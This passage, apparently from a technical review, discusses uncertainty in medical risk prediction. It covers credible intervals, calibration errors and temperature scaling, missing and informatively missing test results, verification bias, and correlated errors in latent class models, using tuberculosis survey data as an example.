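*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly concludes that someone who wants the best average result and knows how the evidence relates to the true state needs to know only the probability of each state. The lecture notes treat risk-averse decision-makers and unknown environments separately. Gerds and Kattan make a more practical objection in a book on medical risk prediction. They think confidence intervals for predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because the intervals are hard to interpret.

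Even on this view, the average has to account for the uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation gives 4.7%, so he should decline. In Sadatsafavi and Riley's example, a 61-year-old heart attack patient called Sam has a predicted risk of death between 3.2% and 5.0%, depending on the prior and on whether the prediction averages over the uncertainty. A plausible treatment threshold of 4% falls inside that range.

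Using averages helped most when data were scarce. With 250 patients from a heart attack trial, one prior and a 2% threshold, predictions based on the average were as useful as ordinary predictions using data from about 327 patients. But in the fully simulated data, averages did slightly worse than ordinary predictions at the highest threshold tested.

Averaging the example patient's probability over Beta(14, 6) makes almost no difference, giving 39%. But this patient's results are also weak evidence about the test, since a negative result in someone who otherwise looks ill suggests a lower sensitivity. Including that evidence brings the average back to 40%.

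Riley and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that prediction models indicate how uncertain their predictions are, even when a single number guides the decision. One reason is that an interval exposes a weak model. They fitted the same kind of model to predict death after a heart attack using data from 40,830 patients and then from 500. The model fitted to 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Another reason is that the interval may show a need for more information. They suggest that if 60% of a patient's risk distribution is below the treatment threshold and 40% above it, the doctor might look for further evidence before acting. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) similarly treats decisions as clear when the whole interval is on one side of the threshold and as ambiguous when the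 interval straddles it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and Riley is an author on papers that argue for each. The remaining question is what sort of information to collect when the interval is wide. In the example with a threshold of 30%, the wider interval includes the threshold, and about 14% of the distribution is below it. Learning the home test's exact sensitivity would change the decision only in those cases, and would be worth less than 0.1 on average on the scale used above. A perfect test of whether the patient is ill would be worth 1.8 with either interval, because it would avoid a harm of 3 in the 60% of cases where the patient is healthy. So whether to test the patient again depends mainly on the 40% probability of illness, while the interval's width matters for whether to study the sources further.

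Researchers can also estimate the value of that further study. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) defines it as the expected increase in net benefit from developing the model on an additional sample of a given size. This value includes the benefit to every future patient, so a gain that is trivial for one person can justify a large study.

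Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing patients the interval by default, since it can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety. But one member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person thought an uncertainty interval might have changed the treatment.

### Doubts that the interval leaves out

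All the intervals so far take the model as given. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much the choice of model matters for the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. They started from a preferred logistic regression with six predictors, then varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital the training patients came from. They trained each of the resulting 594 reasonable versions on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

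| Training patients | What varied | Average width of the 95% range for one patient | Models disagreeing with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Sample only | 22 points | 6% |
| 10,000 | Sample only | 4 points | 1% |
| 10,000 | Sample and all the choices above | 39 points | 11% |

An ordinary interval reflects only the variation between samples, which nearly vanishes with enough data. The variation from the analysts' choices stayed large, and for one patient the range covered 99 points. Yet all the models were about equally good at telling cancer from benign tumours across the whole test set. The 39-point figure depends on which variations the researchers included and on weighting them equally, so it is not a credible interval. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from 1,022 real patients.

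Barreñada and colleagues add that nobody has a single true risk, because everyone belongs to many groups. The example patient's 40% is the frequency of disease among people with the same three results. Among people with those results who are also the same age, the frequency might be 30% or 55%, and either figure would be an equally valid probability for this patient.

An interval computed from a latent class model depends on assumptions, including the number of classes and which sources can share errors. A later section shows how much shared errors can reduce an interval's coverage.

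### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Outcomes can't directly test an interval around one patient's probability of disease, because the patient is either ill or healthy and nobody observes the probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that, as a result, no training objective can ensure that a model's reported uncertainty about its own probabilities matches its actual uncertainty. But labelled cases can show whether the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the patients given an 80% probability of disease are ill.

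The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For each patient, the confidence is the probability of the more likely diagnosis, so the example patient counts as "healthy, 60%". The analyst sorts patients into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its diagnoses that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

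Suppose a method diagnoses 100 patients. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 85% of its diagnoses are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and 65% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A low ECE doesn't make a method useful. If 20% of a population has the disease, calling everyone healthy with 80% confidence gives an ECE of zero.

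Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated if its model of the data is true. This follows almost directly from the definition. In the running example, 40% of people with the patient's results are ill, so a stated probability of 40% matches the frequency. The ideal vote uses the true error rates, but the Dawid–Skene model has to estimate them and also assumes conditional independence.

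To see what happens in practice, Singer and colleagues tested several methods on 39 datasets that people had labelled, covering tasks such as image annotation and sentiment analysis, where reference labels were available. Here are the average calibration errors, in percentage points:

| Method | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
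| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Dawid–Skene and CrowdFM, the pretrained network described earlier, were overconfident. Majority vote, with the vote share as its probability, was underconfident by a similar amount.

Vote share can be underconfident even when the sources are independent. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time on a condition with 50% prevalence, a 2–1 majority is right 90% of the time, but its vote share is only 67%. Adding sources doesn't fix this. With very many independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is practically always right, but its vote share settles at 70%. Singer and colleagues prove more generally that a majority vote by a growing crowd becomes calibrated only if its members are, on average, almost always right.

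One cause of Dawid–Skene's overconfidence is that it relies on a single best estimate of the sources' error rates. Suppose a source has tested five patients who are almost certainly ill, and all five were positive. EM estimates its sensitivity at 100%, so the next negative result rules the disease out. Averaging over the possible sensitivities, starting from a flat prior, gives 86%. If the source's specificity is 90% and the patient's probability of disease was 50% before the test, a negative result then lowers it to 14% instead of zero. Averaging over the possible error rates makes extreme probabilities more moderate.

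Singer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels per item, Dawid–Skene's error was 5.4 points, while majority vote's was 12.3. Shared errors are the other likely cause, and more data would not remove them.

### Rescaling with labelled cases

*Temperature scaling*, the correction in the table's last column, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a yes/no diagnosis, this means dividing the log odds by T. With T = 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91% and one of 60% becomes 55%. The analyst chooses the T that makes the known diagnoses in a separate set of labelled cases most probable. The more likely diagnosis stays the same for every patient.

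A single temperature cannot correct every kind of error. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, even when the disease is rare. With T = 2, a 2% probability of disease becomes 12.5%. Scaling also did little for majority vote. Singer and colleagues therefore tried averaging the probabilities from majority vote, Dawid–Skene and the method being corrected before scaling them. This lowered majority vote's error to 8.5 points, but Dawid–Skene's error was 7.2 points, higher than with scaling alone.

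They also tested panels of language models, using ten small open models and one from OpenAI. One task had 800 pairs of sentences, where the models judged whether the second followed from the first. The other had 265 multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge. The paper's figures for these panels don't agree with each other:

| Place in the paper | Dawid–Skene | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 8.9 | 1.5 |
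| Appendix table for the sentence pairs | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Main table, one row for a language-model panel | 17.1 | 9.2 |

The figures in the main text and the appendix are close enough that they could describe the same sentence pairs. The row in the main table doesn't name its dataset and may be for the clinical questions. In every version, Dawid–Skene is worse calibrated than majority vote by seven or eight points.

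On the sentence pairs, majority vote's error was only 1.5 to 2 points, so it was close to calibrated, although the paper describes it as underconfident for language models as well as people. When human annotators labelled the same pairs, its error was 16.9 points. Language models probably share more of their mistakes than people do, so a large majority among them is less reliable than one among independent voters, and the vote share happens to be about the right confidence. Temperature scaling raised majority vote's error from 2.0 to 11.9 points, while it cut Dawid–Skene's from 9.2 to 2.0. These results cover only two tasks and mostly small models, so they are a weak guide to how a panel of stronger models would behave.

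All of these checks depend on accurate labels. Suppose a method's 99% probabilities are exactly right, but one reference label in ten is wrong at random. The method will seem to be right only 89% of the time, which makes it look overconfident by ten points. In medicine, the reference label is often the majority opinion of several experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2026) compared three radiologists with the majority label of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched that label about 95% of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

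## Missing results, and why they are missing

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every source reported on every patient, which is rarely true of medical records. Nguyen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities*, used data from 16,247 visits to a multicentre Alzheimer's study, and only 24.3% of the visits had spinal-fluid results. What an analyst should do about a gap depends on why it is there. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

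- **Missing completely at random.** The gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tray of blood samples.
- **Missing at random.** The chance of a gap depends only on recorded data. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, whether a thyroid nodule gets molecular testing may depend on the grade a pathologist gave its cells. If that grade is on record and nothing else influences the choice, the gaps are missing at random, even though they follow a strict rule.
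- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the missing result itself, or on something relevant that nobody recorded. *The Application of Multimodal Data Fusion Algorithm MULTINet in Postoperative Risk Assessment* points out that critically ill patients may be unable to complete some examinations. If the record does not show how ill they were, their gaps belong here.

In symbols, let R be the pattern of gaps. The results are missing at random if

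P(R | recorded data, unrecorded data) = P(R | recorded data)

In a latent class model, the unrecorded data always include the true state. So among patients with the same recorded data, the ill and the healthy must be equally likely to have a missing result.

### Leaving the source out

When results are missing at random, the analyst can drop the missing source from the odds formula, as long as the formula keeps the recorded data that determined whose results are missing. Suppose the example patient has the symptom and a negative home test but never had an X-ray. The AI reading would have been positive or negative with probabilities of 85% and 15% if the patient is ill, and 20% and 80% if the patient is healthy. Each pair adds up to 1, so summing over the possible results (*marginalising*) gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The patient's odds then depend on the prior and the other two sources,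 which give the 14% from the first section.

This figure already allows for what the X-ray might have shown. The AI reader would flag 29% of patients like this one. A flag would raise the probability to 40%, and a negative reading would lower it to 3%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is 14%.

EM handles gaps in the same way. The E-step multiplies likelihoods only over the sources that reported on a patient, and the M-step estimates a source's error rates only from the patients it reported on. Some results are partly missing, as when a participant cannot tell whether a faint line on a test strip counts. *Probabilistic Inference from Arbitrary Uncertainty using Mixtures of Factorized Generalized Gaussians* (Ruiz, López-de-Teruel and Garrido, 1998) extends EM to learn from such records by giving each possible value a likelihood. A fully missing result is then the special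 case in which every value has the same likelihood.

A missing result can make a diagnosis look more certain. The example patient has a 60% probability of being healthy with the positive AI reading and 86% without it. A missing result can also narrow the credible interval. In the previous section, the patient's interval of 22% to 53% came entirely from uncertainty about the home test's sensitivity. Without the home test, a patient with the symptom and a positive AI reading has a 68% probability of disease, and the interval shrinks to a point because the test's sensitivity no longer affects the result. The interval measures how well the analyst knows the error rates of the sources used, so it doesn't show that a useful test is missing.

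### Drawing the missing test

Donnat and colleagues describe two ways to handle people in the COVID-19 antibody study who answered the questionnaire but have no test result. One is to remove the test from the network. If nobody in the dataset had a test, this version could not be used to identify which of its two groups was infected, because only the test's prior indicates which is which.

The other version keeps the test and fills in the missing results. In each round, the algorithm draws a diagnosis and a test result together for every untested person. Take the person from the earlier table, whose risk factors gave a 30% probability of infection and who had seven of the 14 symptoms, but suppose there is no test result. The questionnaire alone gives a probability of 74.4%. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the four possible draws have these probabilities:

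| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 52.1% | 22.3% | 74.4% |
| Not infected | 1.3% | 24.3% | 25.6% |

The algorithm then re-estimates every rate by counting, as before, with the drawn test results alongside the real ones. (The paper's appendix swaps the names of the two steps, calling the draw the M-step.)

The simulated test result adds no information about this person. The person counts as infected in 98% of the rounds that draw a positive result and 48% of the rounds that draw a negative one. The average over all rounds is 74%, the same as from the questionnaire alone. Software that stored a single simulated result as if it were real would wrongly report 98% or 48%, depending on chance.

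Drawn test results add no information about the test's accuracy either. Suppose 40 infected people have real results, 30 of them positive, and another 20 infected people have none. The real results give a sensitivity of 75%. If the current estimate is 70%, the algorithm draws about 14 positives among the 20, and the new estimate is 44/60, or 73%. Later rounds bring it to around 75%, which the real results alone give immediately. The drawn results slow the algorithm down, and an analyst who counted them as real, for 60 tested people instead of 40, would calculate a standard error of 5.6 percentage points instead of the correct 6.8.

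Donnat and colleagues suggest, as an enhancement, giving the imputed tests their own sensitivity and specificity, with Beta(2, 2) priors centred on 50%. The only reason they give is that the prior for imputed results may differ. One benefit is that the estimates for the real test then come from real results alone. But no data inform the second pair of rates, because the algorithm drew the imputed results from them, so their values vary over the range that the prior allows. Leaving untested people out of the test's counts would be simpler and have the same benefit.

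### When one result decides who gets the next

Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, take a screening test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Staff then biopsy everyone who tested positive but only a random tenth of those who tested negative. In this example, the biopsy is always right.

| Screening test | Ill, all patients | Healthy, all patients | Ill, with biopsy | Healthy, with biopsy |
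|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Negative | 30 | 810 | 3 | 81 |

An analyst who uses only the patients with a biopsy will estimate a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%, because of *verification bias*. Counting each biopsied patient with a negative test ten times corrects this, since each represents ten patients with negative tests. The 3 and the 81 become 30 and 810, and the estimates return to 70% and 90%.

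Begg and Greenes proposed this kind of correction in 1983. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states that the correction requires verification to be missing at random, meaning that the disease may influence who gets verified only through the test result and other recorded information. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the extension to several screening tests, whose results can all affect who gets verified.

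The correction also needs some verified patients in every group, so it can't help if staff verify nobody below a threshold. This happened in the Ugandan study, where only people with an X-ray score above 0.1 gave sputum. It also happened in the South African survey that Keter, Lynen and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, where about half the participants had no sputum test. A latent class model can still produce figures for the untested group, but they depend on the model's assumptions holding there too.

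Even when the condition holds, a few patients can carry most of the weight. In the example, three ill patients stand for thirty. If chance had put two of them in the sample instead, the corrected sensitivity would be 78%, and with five it would be 58%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants and checked how often 95% intervals for the area under the ROC curve contained the true value:

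| Participants verified | Chance of finding no false negatives | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 77% |
| 30% | 41% | 89% |
| 60% | 1% | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low results | 98% | 67% |

Here a false negative is a verified ill person whose result was in the lowest fifth. The last row shows that a high overall verification rate does not help if it misses the people with low results. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer, which had found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

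### When nobody recorded the reason

Suppose that doctors choose which 84 of the 840 patients with negative tests get a biopsy, going by an impression they don't write down. Their impressions are fairly good, so they pick 12 of the 30 ill patients and 72 of the 810 healthy ones. The analyst sees that a tenth of the negatives had a biopsy, multiplies the 12 by ten, and concludes that 120 of the negatives were ill. The corrected sensitivity is then 70/190, or 37%, but the true sensitivity is 70%. The records would look the same if the doctors had chosen at random and 120 of the 840 really were ill.

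People also choose which results to report. If half of those who test negative at home never report the result, a test with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity will seem to have 82% sensitivity and 90% specificity, even if the analyst knows who is ill.

In hospital records, whether a test result is missing often depends on how ill the patient is. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over a year. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. They also compared the timing of orders with the test results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

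*Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge* followed older people who had visited an emergency department. Patients with no sodium test died at about a third of the rate of those with normal sodium (hazard ratio 0.36), presumably because doctors had seen less reason to test them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared patients by the health grade that anaesthetists assign before surgery. Patients in grade 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in grade 1, the healthiest grade, so a study that keeps only patients with plenty of data will select the sicker ones.

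These studies measured survival or general health, so they do not show how much a test order reveals about any particular diagnosis. A missing result can also suggest either good or poor health. A missing X-ray may mean that the patient seemed well, while a blank questionnaire may mean that the patient was too ill to fill it in.

### Using the gap as a source

If a gap carries information, the model can use it. Suppose doctors order an X-ray for 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, for reasons unrelated to the recorded symptom and home test. "No X-ray" then becomes a third possible result from the AI reader, which the Dawid–Skene model can handle because it allows any number of categories. For a patient with the symptom and a negative home test, the figures are:

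| AI reader | Probability if ill | Probability if healthy | Likelihood ratio | Patient's probability | Probability if the order is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No X-ray | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 4% | 14% |
| Negative | 12% | 24% | 0.50 | 7% | 3% |
| Positive | 68% | 6% | 11.3 | 64% | 40% |

If the doctors ordered X-rays simply because patients had the symptom, this calculation would count the symptom twice. The conditional independence assumption must therefore cover the doctors' decisions as well as the sources' errors.

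*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 articles on prediction models that use information about which results are recorded or missing. In 24 of them, the models included an indicator for a missing result or a summary such as the number of tests ordered. This is easy, but it can double the number of predictors and may not capture complicated patterns in how clinicians order tests.

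A larger problem is that doctors' test-ordering habits change, sometimes because of the model. A doctor who learns that a cholesterol measurement affects a risk score may start measuring everyone's cholesterol, and then a missing value no longer suggests that the patient looked healthy. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) simulated this with 20,000 people and one predictor, which was missing for about half of them, mostly those at low risk. The table compares the area under the ROC curve for a model that included an indicator for missing values and one that filled them in from the recorded data. A model built and tested with no missing values scored 0.663.

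| When the model is in use | Gap indicator | Filled-in values |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordering habits | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random half measured | 0.541 | 0.663 |

When measurement habits stayed the same, the indicator model did better than the complete-data model because a missing result also reflected an unrecorded risk factor. When everyone was measured, the indicator model ranked people as well as the complete-data model, but its predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average. This happened because it had learned to associate being measured with high risk. Groenwold concludes that the choice of method should depend on why results will be missing once the model is in use.

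### Modelling the gap and varying the assumption

Another approach is to fit a separate model to each combination of available sources. According to Sisk and colleagues, this requires no assumption about how the gaps relate to other variables, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023, and many combinations will have few patients.

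Other methods in the review jointly model the disease and which tests are ordered, for instance by linking them through an unobserved quantity such as illness severity. These methods take a lot of computing and often require the assumption that, for a given value of that quantity, knowing which tests were ordered gives no further information about the disease. This assumption can't be tested on data with the same gaps.

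The alternative is to vary the untestable assumption and report how much the answer changes. In the example of the doctors' unrecorded impressions, suppose an ill patient with a negative test was *r* times as likely to get a biopsy as a healthy one. The number of ill patients among the 840 negatives is then 840 / (1 + 6*r*), where 6 is the ratio of healthy to ill patients among the negatives who had a biopsy (72 to 12).

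| Assumed *r* | Ill patients with a negative test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 37% | 89% |
| 2 | 65 | 52% | 90% |
| 4.5 (the truth) | 30 | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 17 | 80% | 90% |

The specificity barely changes with *r*, so the analyst can report it with some confidence, but the sensitivity depends almost entirely on *r*. With no assumption about the 756 negatives who had no biopsy, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 85%. A Bayesian analyst could ask the doctors how they chose whom to biopsy and turn their answers into a prior for *r*. The interval for the sensitivity would stay wide no matter how many patients joined the study, as happens with any parameter that the data do not identify.

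### AI models with missing inputs

AI models that combine scans, laboratory results and clinical notes face the same problem. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing medical methods for assuming random patterns of missing data. One common design treats a missing input as providing no evidence, much like a likelihood ratio of 1. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (2026) uses this design to predict cancer survival, and its predictions were better calibrated than those of the comparison methods on four public datasets. But if doctors' suspicions determine which inputs are missing, the absence of an input is itself evidence about the patient's condition.

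Nguyen and colleagues fill in the missing inputs instead. Their model classifies each visit as cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, using clinical records, biological samples (a genetic result and spinal fluid) and measurements from brain scans. It replaces each missing input with a random draw from a predicted range of plausible values, then makes the diagnosis. During training, a second model is given the diagnosis and scores each draw, so that the filled-in scan measurements for someone with Alzheimer's tend to show a shrunken brain. New patients have no known diagnosis, so the second model is used only during training.

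They tested it on visits by people whose data they had not used for training, with whatever inputs each visit had:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 59.6% | 2.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 58.7% | 7.3 |
| AnyMod | 58.6% | 5.9 |
| MoE-Retriever | 54.5% | 17.0 |

The first three methods are almost equally accurate, but some give more trustworthy probabilities than others. Accuracy is modest for all of them, partly because the researchers left out the memory and thinking tests that the study's doctors used to make the diagnosis.

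The random draws account for much of the difference in calibration. Averaged over all seven combinations of inputs, random draws gave a calibration error of 3.4 points and an accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 6.6 points and 54.6% for a single average value. Training only on average values leaves out the other values that a missing test could have had, which makes the classifier overconfident.

The model's advantage shrank when the researchers applied temperature scaling to every method, using labelled cases to fit a separate temperature for each combination. On an Australian study that none of the methods had trained on, the corrected model and XGBoost both had an error of 4.2 points. On another outside study, the model's error was 8.7 points and XGBoost's was 7.6. The test over all seven combinations also can't show how the model copes with informative gaps, because the researchers created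 the gaps in that test by hiding data that had been collected.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, points out that the size of prediction sets is usually set using labelled cases, which may not have the same inputs available as the new cases. If a fifth of patients are missing an input, a method can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 95% of the patients who have every input and only 70% of the others. Moayedikia's method sets a separate threshold for each combination of available inputs. It met the coverage target for every combination in a simulated problem and three standard benchmarks, none of them clinical.

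Moayedikia also argues that a model should report more uncertainty when an input is missing. That is right on average but not for every patient, since the example patient's diagnosis was less certain with the X-ray than without it. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of inputs also requires many labelled cases, because four inputs have 15 combinations and each one needs its own. The guarantee for a combination assumes that future patients with those inputs resemble the labelled ones, which may stop being true when doctors change whom they test.

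## When sources make the same mistakes

The simplest way to break the independence assumption is to count one source twice. In the first section's example, a second version of the AI reader always agrees with the first. Treating the two as independent wrongly raises the patient's probability of disease from 40% to 74%, which changes the more likely diagnosis from healthy to ill.

Real pairs of sources usually fall between full independence and full agreement. Each version of the reader flags 85% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. If their errors are independent, both versions flag 72% of the ill and 4% of the healthy. If their errors are identical, the figures are 85% and 20%. The table shows cases in between, with the same correlation between the two versions' results among the ill as among the healthy.

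| Correlation between the readers | Likelihood ratio of two positive readings | Patient's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 4.25 | 40% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 removes about two-fifths of the spurious rise. For a patient with two positive readings, shared false alarms are the main problem. The probability of disease is 36% if the readers always raise the same false alarms but miss cases independently, and 77% if they always miss the same cases but raise false alarms independently. For a patient with two negative readings, shared misses are the main problem.

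Shared mistakes distort the results more when the analyst also has to estimate the error rates. Suppose a dataset contains the home test and both versions of the AI reader, and the analyst applies the formulas for three independent sources. The two versions always agree, which two independent sources could do only if neither ever erred. The formulas therefore give both versions a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and set the prevalence at 33%, the share of people the reader flags. The home test's estimated sensitivity drops from 70% to 38%, because the formulas count the reader's false alarms as cases that the home test missed. They also give anyone with a positive AI reading a 100% probability of disease. With 5,000 patients, the 95% interval for the prevalence would run from about 32% to 34%, far from the true 20%. Pepe and Janes, who derived the formulas, warn that the estimates "clearly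 have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

### Tuberculosis in KwaZulu-Natal

Keter and colleagues encountered the same problem in real data. They analysed a health survey from a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, in which 4,976 people had sputum tests because they had reported a symptom or had a suspicious chest X-ray. There were six sources of evidence on whether each person had tuberculosis. Four were symptoms, a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, and scores from two versions of CAD4TB, a program that rates X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The other two were sputum tests: Xpert Ultra, which looks for the bacterium's DNA, and culture, which tries to grow it.

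They first fitted a latent class model with independent errors, then one in which some sources could share errors:

| | Share positive | Sensitivity / specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity / specificity, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symptom | 17.1% | 20.5% / 83.6% | 27.5% / 83.0% |
| Radiologist, any abnormality | 34.0% | 90.4% / 79.3% | 83.1% / 66.8% |
| CAD4TB, older version | 20.7% | 84.6% / 94.4% | 79.1% / 80.1% |
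| CAD4TB, newer version | 18.0% | 88.2% / 98.4% | 79.7% / 82.6% |
| Xpert Ultra | 1.0% | 11.7% / 100% | 60.0% / 99.3% |
| Culture | 1.1% | 11.5% / 99.8% | 76.1% / 99.9% |
| **Estimated prevalence** | | 18.6% (17.4% to 19.8%) | 1.1% (0.8% to 1.5%) |

Assuming independent errors instead of shared errors raised the model's estimate of tuberculosis prevalence about 17-fold and implied that culture misses almost nine in ten cases.

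The problem comes mostly from people without tuberculosis. Pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and past tuberculosis can all make lungs look abnormal, and the first two also cause coughs. The radiologist and both versions of the software look at the same image, so they tend to raise false alarms about the same people. If 1.1% of the participants had tuberculosis and the two software versions erred independently, they would flag about 200 people in common. The independence model's estimates put that number at nearly 700. A model without shared errors can only account for that much agreement by putting those people in the same class. The sputum tests could not outweigh this agreement because only 75 people were positive on either one. The class labelled "tuberculosis" therefore became, roughly, the people with abnormal-looking lungs, and its size is close to the 18.0% of participants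 whom the newer software flagged.

The interval of 17.4% to 19.8% did not show that the estimate was wrong because it measures only sampling error and assumes that the model is right. A perfect test that found 18.6% of the same 4,976 people ill would have given almost the same interval, 17.5% to 19.7%. A larger survey would have narrowed the model's interval around the wrong figure.

Simple arithmetic would have raised the alarm sooner. A prevalence of 18.6% and a sensitivity of 11.5% imply about 106 positive cultures among the ill alone, but the laboratory found only 55 in total. (The priors may explain the mismatch, since the sputum tests' estimates fit their own positive rates so badly.)

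The estimates remained implausible when the model allowed shared errors only in people with tuberculosis. In that version, the X-ray readings could share errors with one another, and so could the two sputum tests. Estimated prevalence rose to 20.5% and culture's estimated sensitivity fell to 5.6%. The estimates became plausible only when symptoms and the three X-ray readings could also share errors in healthy people, who made up about 99% of the sample.

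The data alone gave weak grounds for preferring that last model. Keter and colleagues compared the models by deviance, a measure of misfit for which lower is better. It was 5,205.7 with independent errors, 5,025.0 with shared errors among the ill, and 5,017.3 with shared errors in both groups. The last step added terms for six pairs of sources and lowered the deviance by less than 8 points, yet it moved the estimated prevalence from 20.5% to 1.1%. Outside evidence rules out the 20.5% figure much more firmly. Other reports put population prevalence at about 0.8%, and published estimates of culture's sensitivity run from 73% to 95%.

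Keter and colleagues also built outside knowledge into their priors. For example, they assumed that culture has about an 80% chance of detecting a case that Xpert Ultra has missed, so their 76.1% estimate for culture partly reflects that assumption. Their final model, which adjusts for age, sex and HIV status, estimates the prevalence at 0.9% (interval 0.6% to 1.3%).

Shared errors can also make a source look better than it is. Before the survey, Keter and colleagues tried their method on data from 749 children with suspected tuberculosis in two Cape Town hospitals. Three of the five tests, including culture, used sputum, and all three are more likely to miss a child who has few bacteria. The model with independent errors treated agreement among these tests as evidence of accuracy, and it estimated culture's sensitivity at 99.9%. When the model allowed the sputum tests and a skin test to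 share errors among the ill, the estimate fell to 75.3%. When it also allowed the skin test and the X-ray to share errors among the healthy, the estimate rose to 88.0%, with an interval from 61.8% to 98.4%. The last two models fit almost equally well, with deviances of 104.7 and 102.1.

### Modelling the shared errors

A model can let sources share errors in several ways, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose the two AI readers each flag 20% of healthy people, and the correlation between their false alarms is 0.5.

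The most direct method adds a covariance term to the probability that both sources are positive:

P(both positive | healthy) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 12%

Subtil and colleagues' general rule has one such term for each group. The same amount is added to the probability that both readers are negative and subtracted from the probability of each of the two ways they can disagree, so each reader's own false-alarm rate stays at 20%. The term has an upper limit, here 0.16, above which some combination of results would have a negative probability. With more sources the limits become complicated, and Okkaoglu and colleagues note that the computational methods for enforcing them can distort the priors.

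A *log-linear* model avoids those limits. For each pattern of results, it adds up one term for every positive source and an extra term for every pair that is positive together. It then converts these sums into probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. The pair's term is the log of an odds ratio. In the example, this ratio is 13.5, meaning the odds that the second reader flags a healthy person are 13.5 times as high if the first reader has done so. Calculating a source's sensitivity then requires adding up the probabilities of every pattern in which that source is positive.

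Keter and colleagues used *sequential regression*, which puts the sources in order. The first result depends only on the true state, the second on the true state and the first result, and so on. In the example, the second reader flags 60% of the healthy people whom the first reader flagged, and 10% of the other healthy people. Clinicians can judge numbers like these more easily than covariances, so their knowledge is easier to use as priors. The order can also follow the clinic's routine, from symptoms to X-ray to sputum.

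The *latent trait* model explains shared errors by a hidden characteristic of the patient, such as the number of bacteria in the body. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, let a test's sensitivity for patient *i* be

logistic(α + β × sᵢ)

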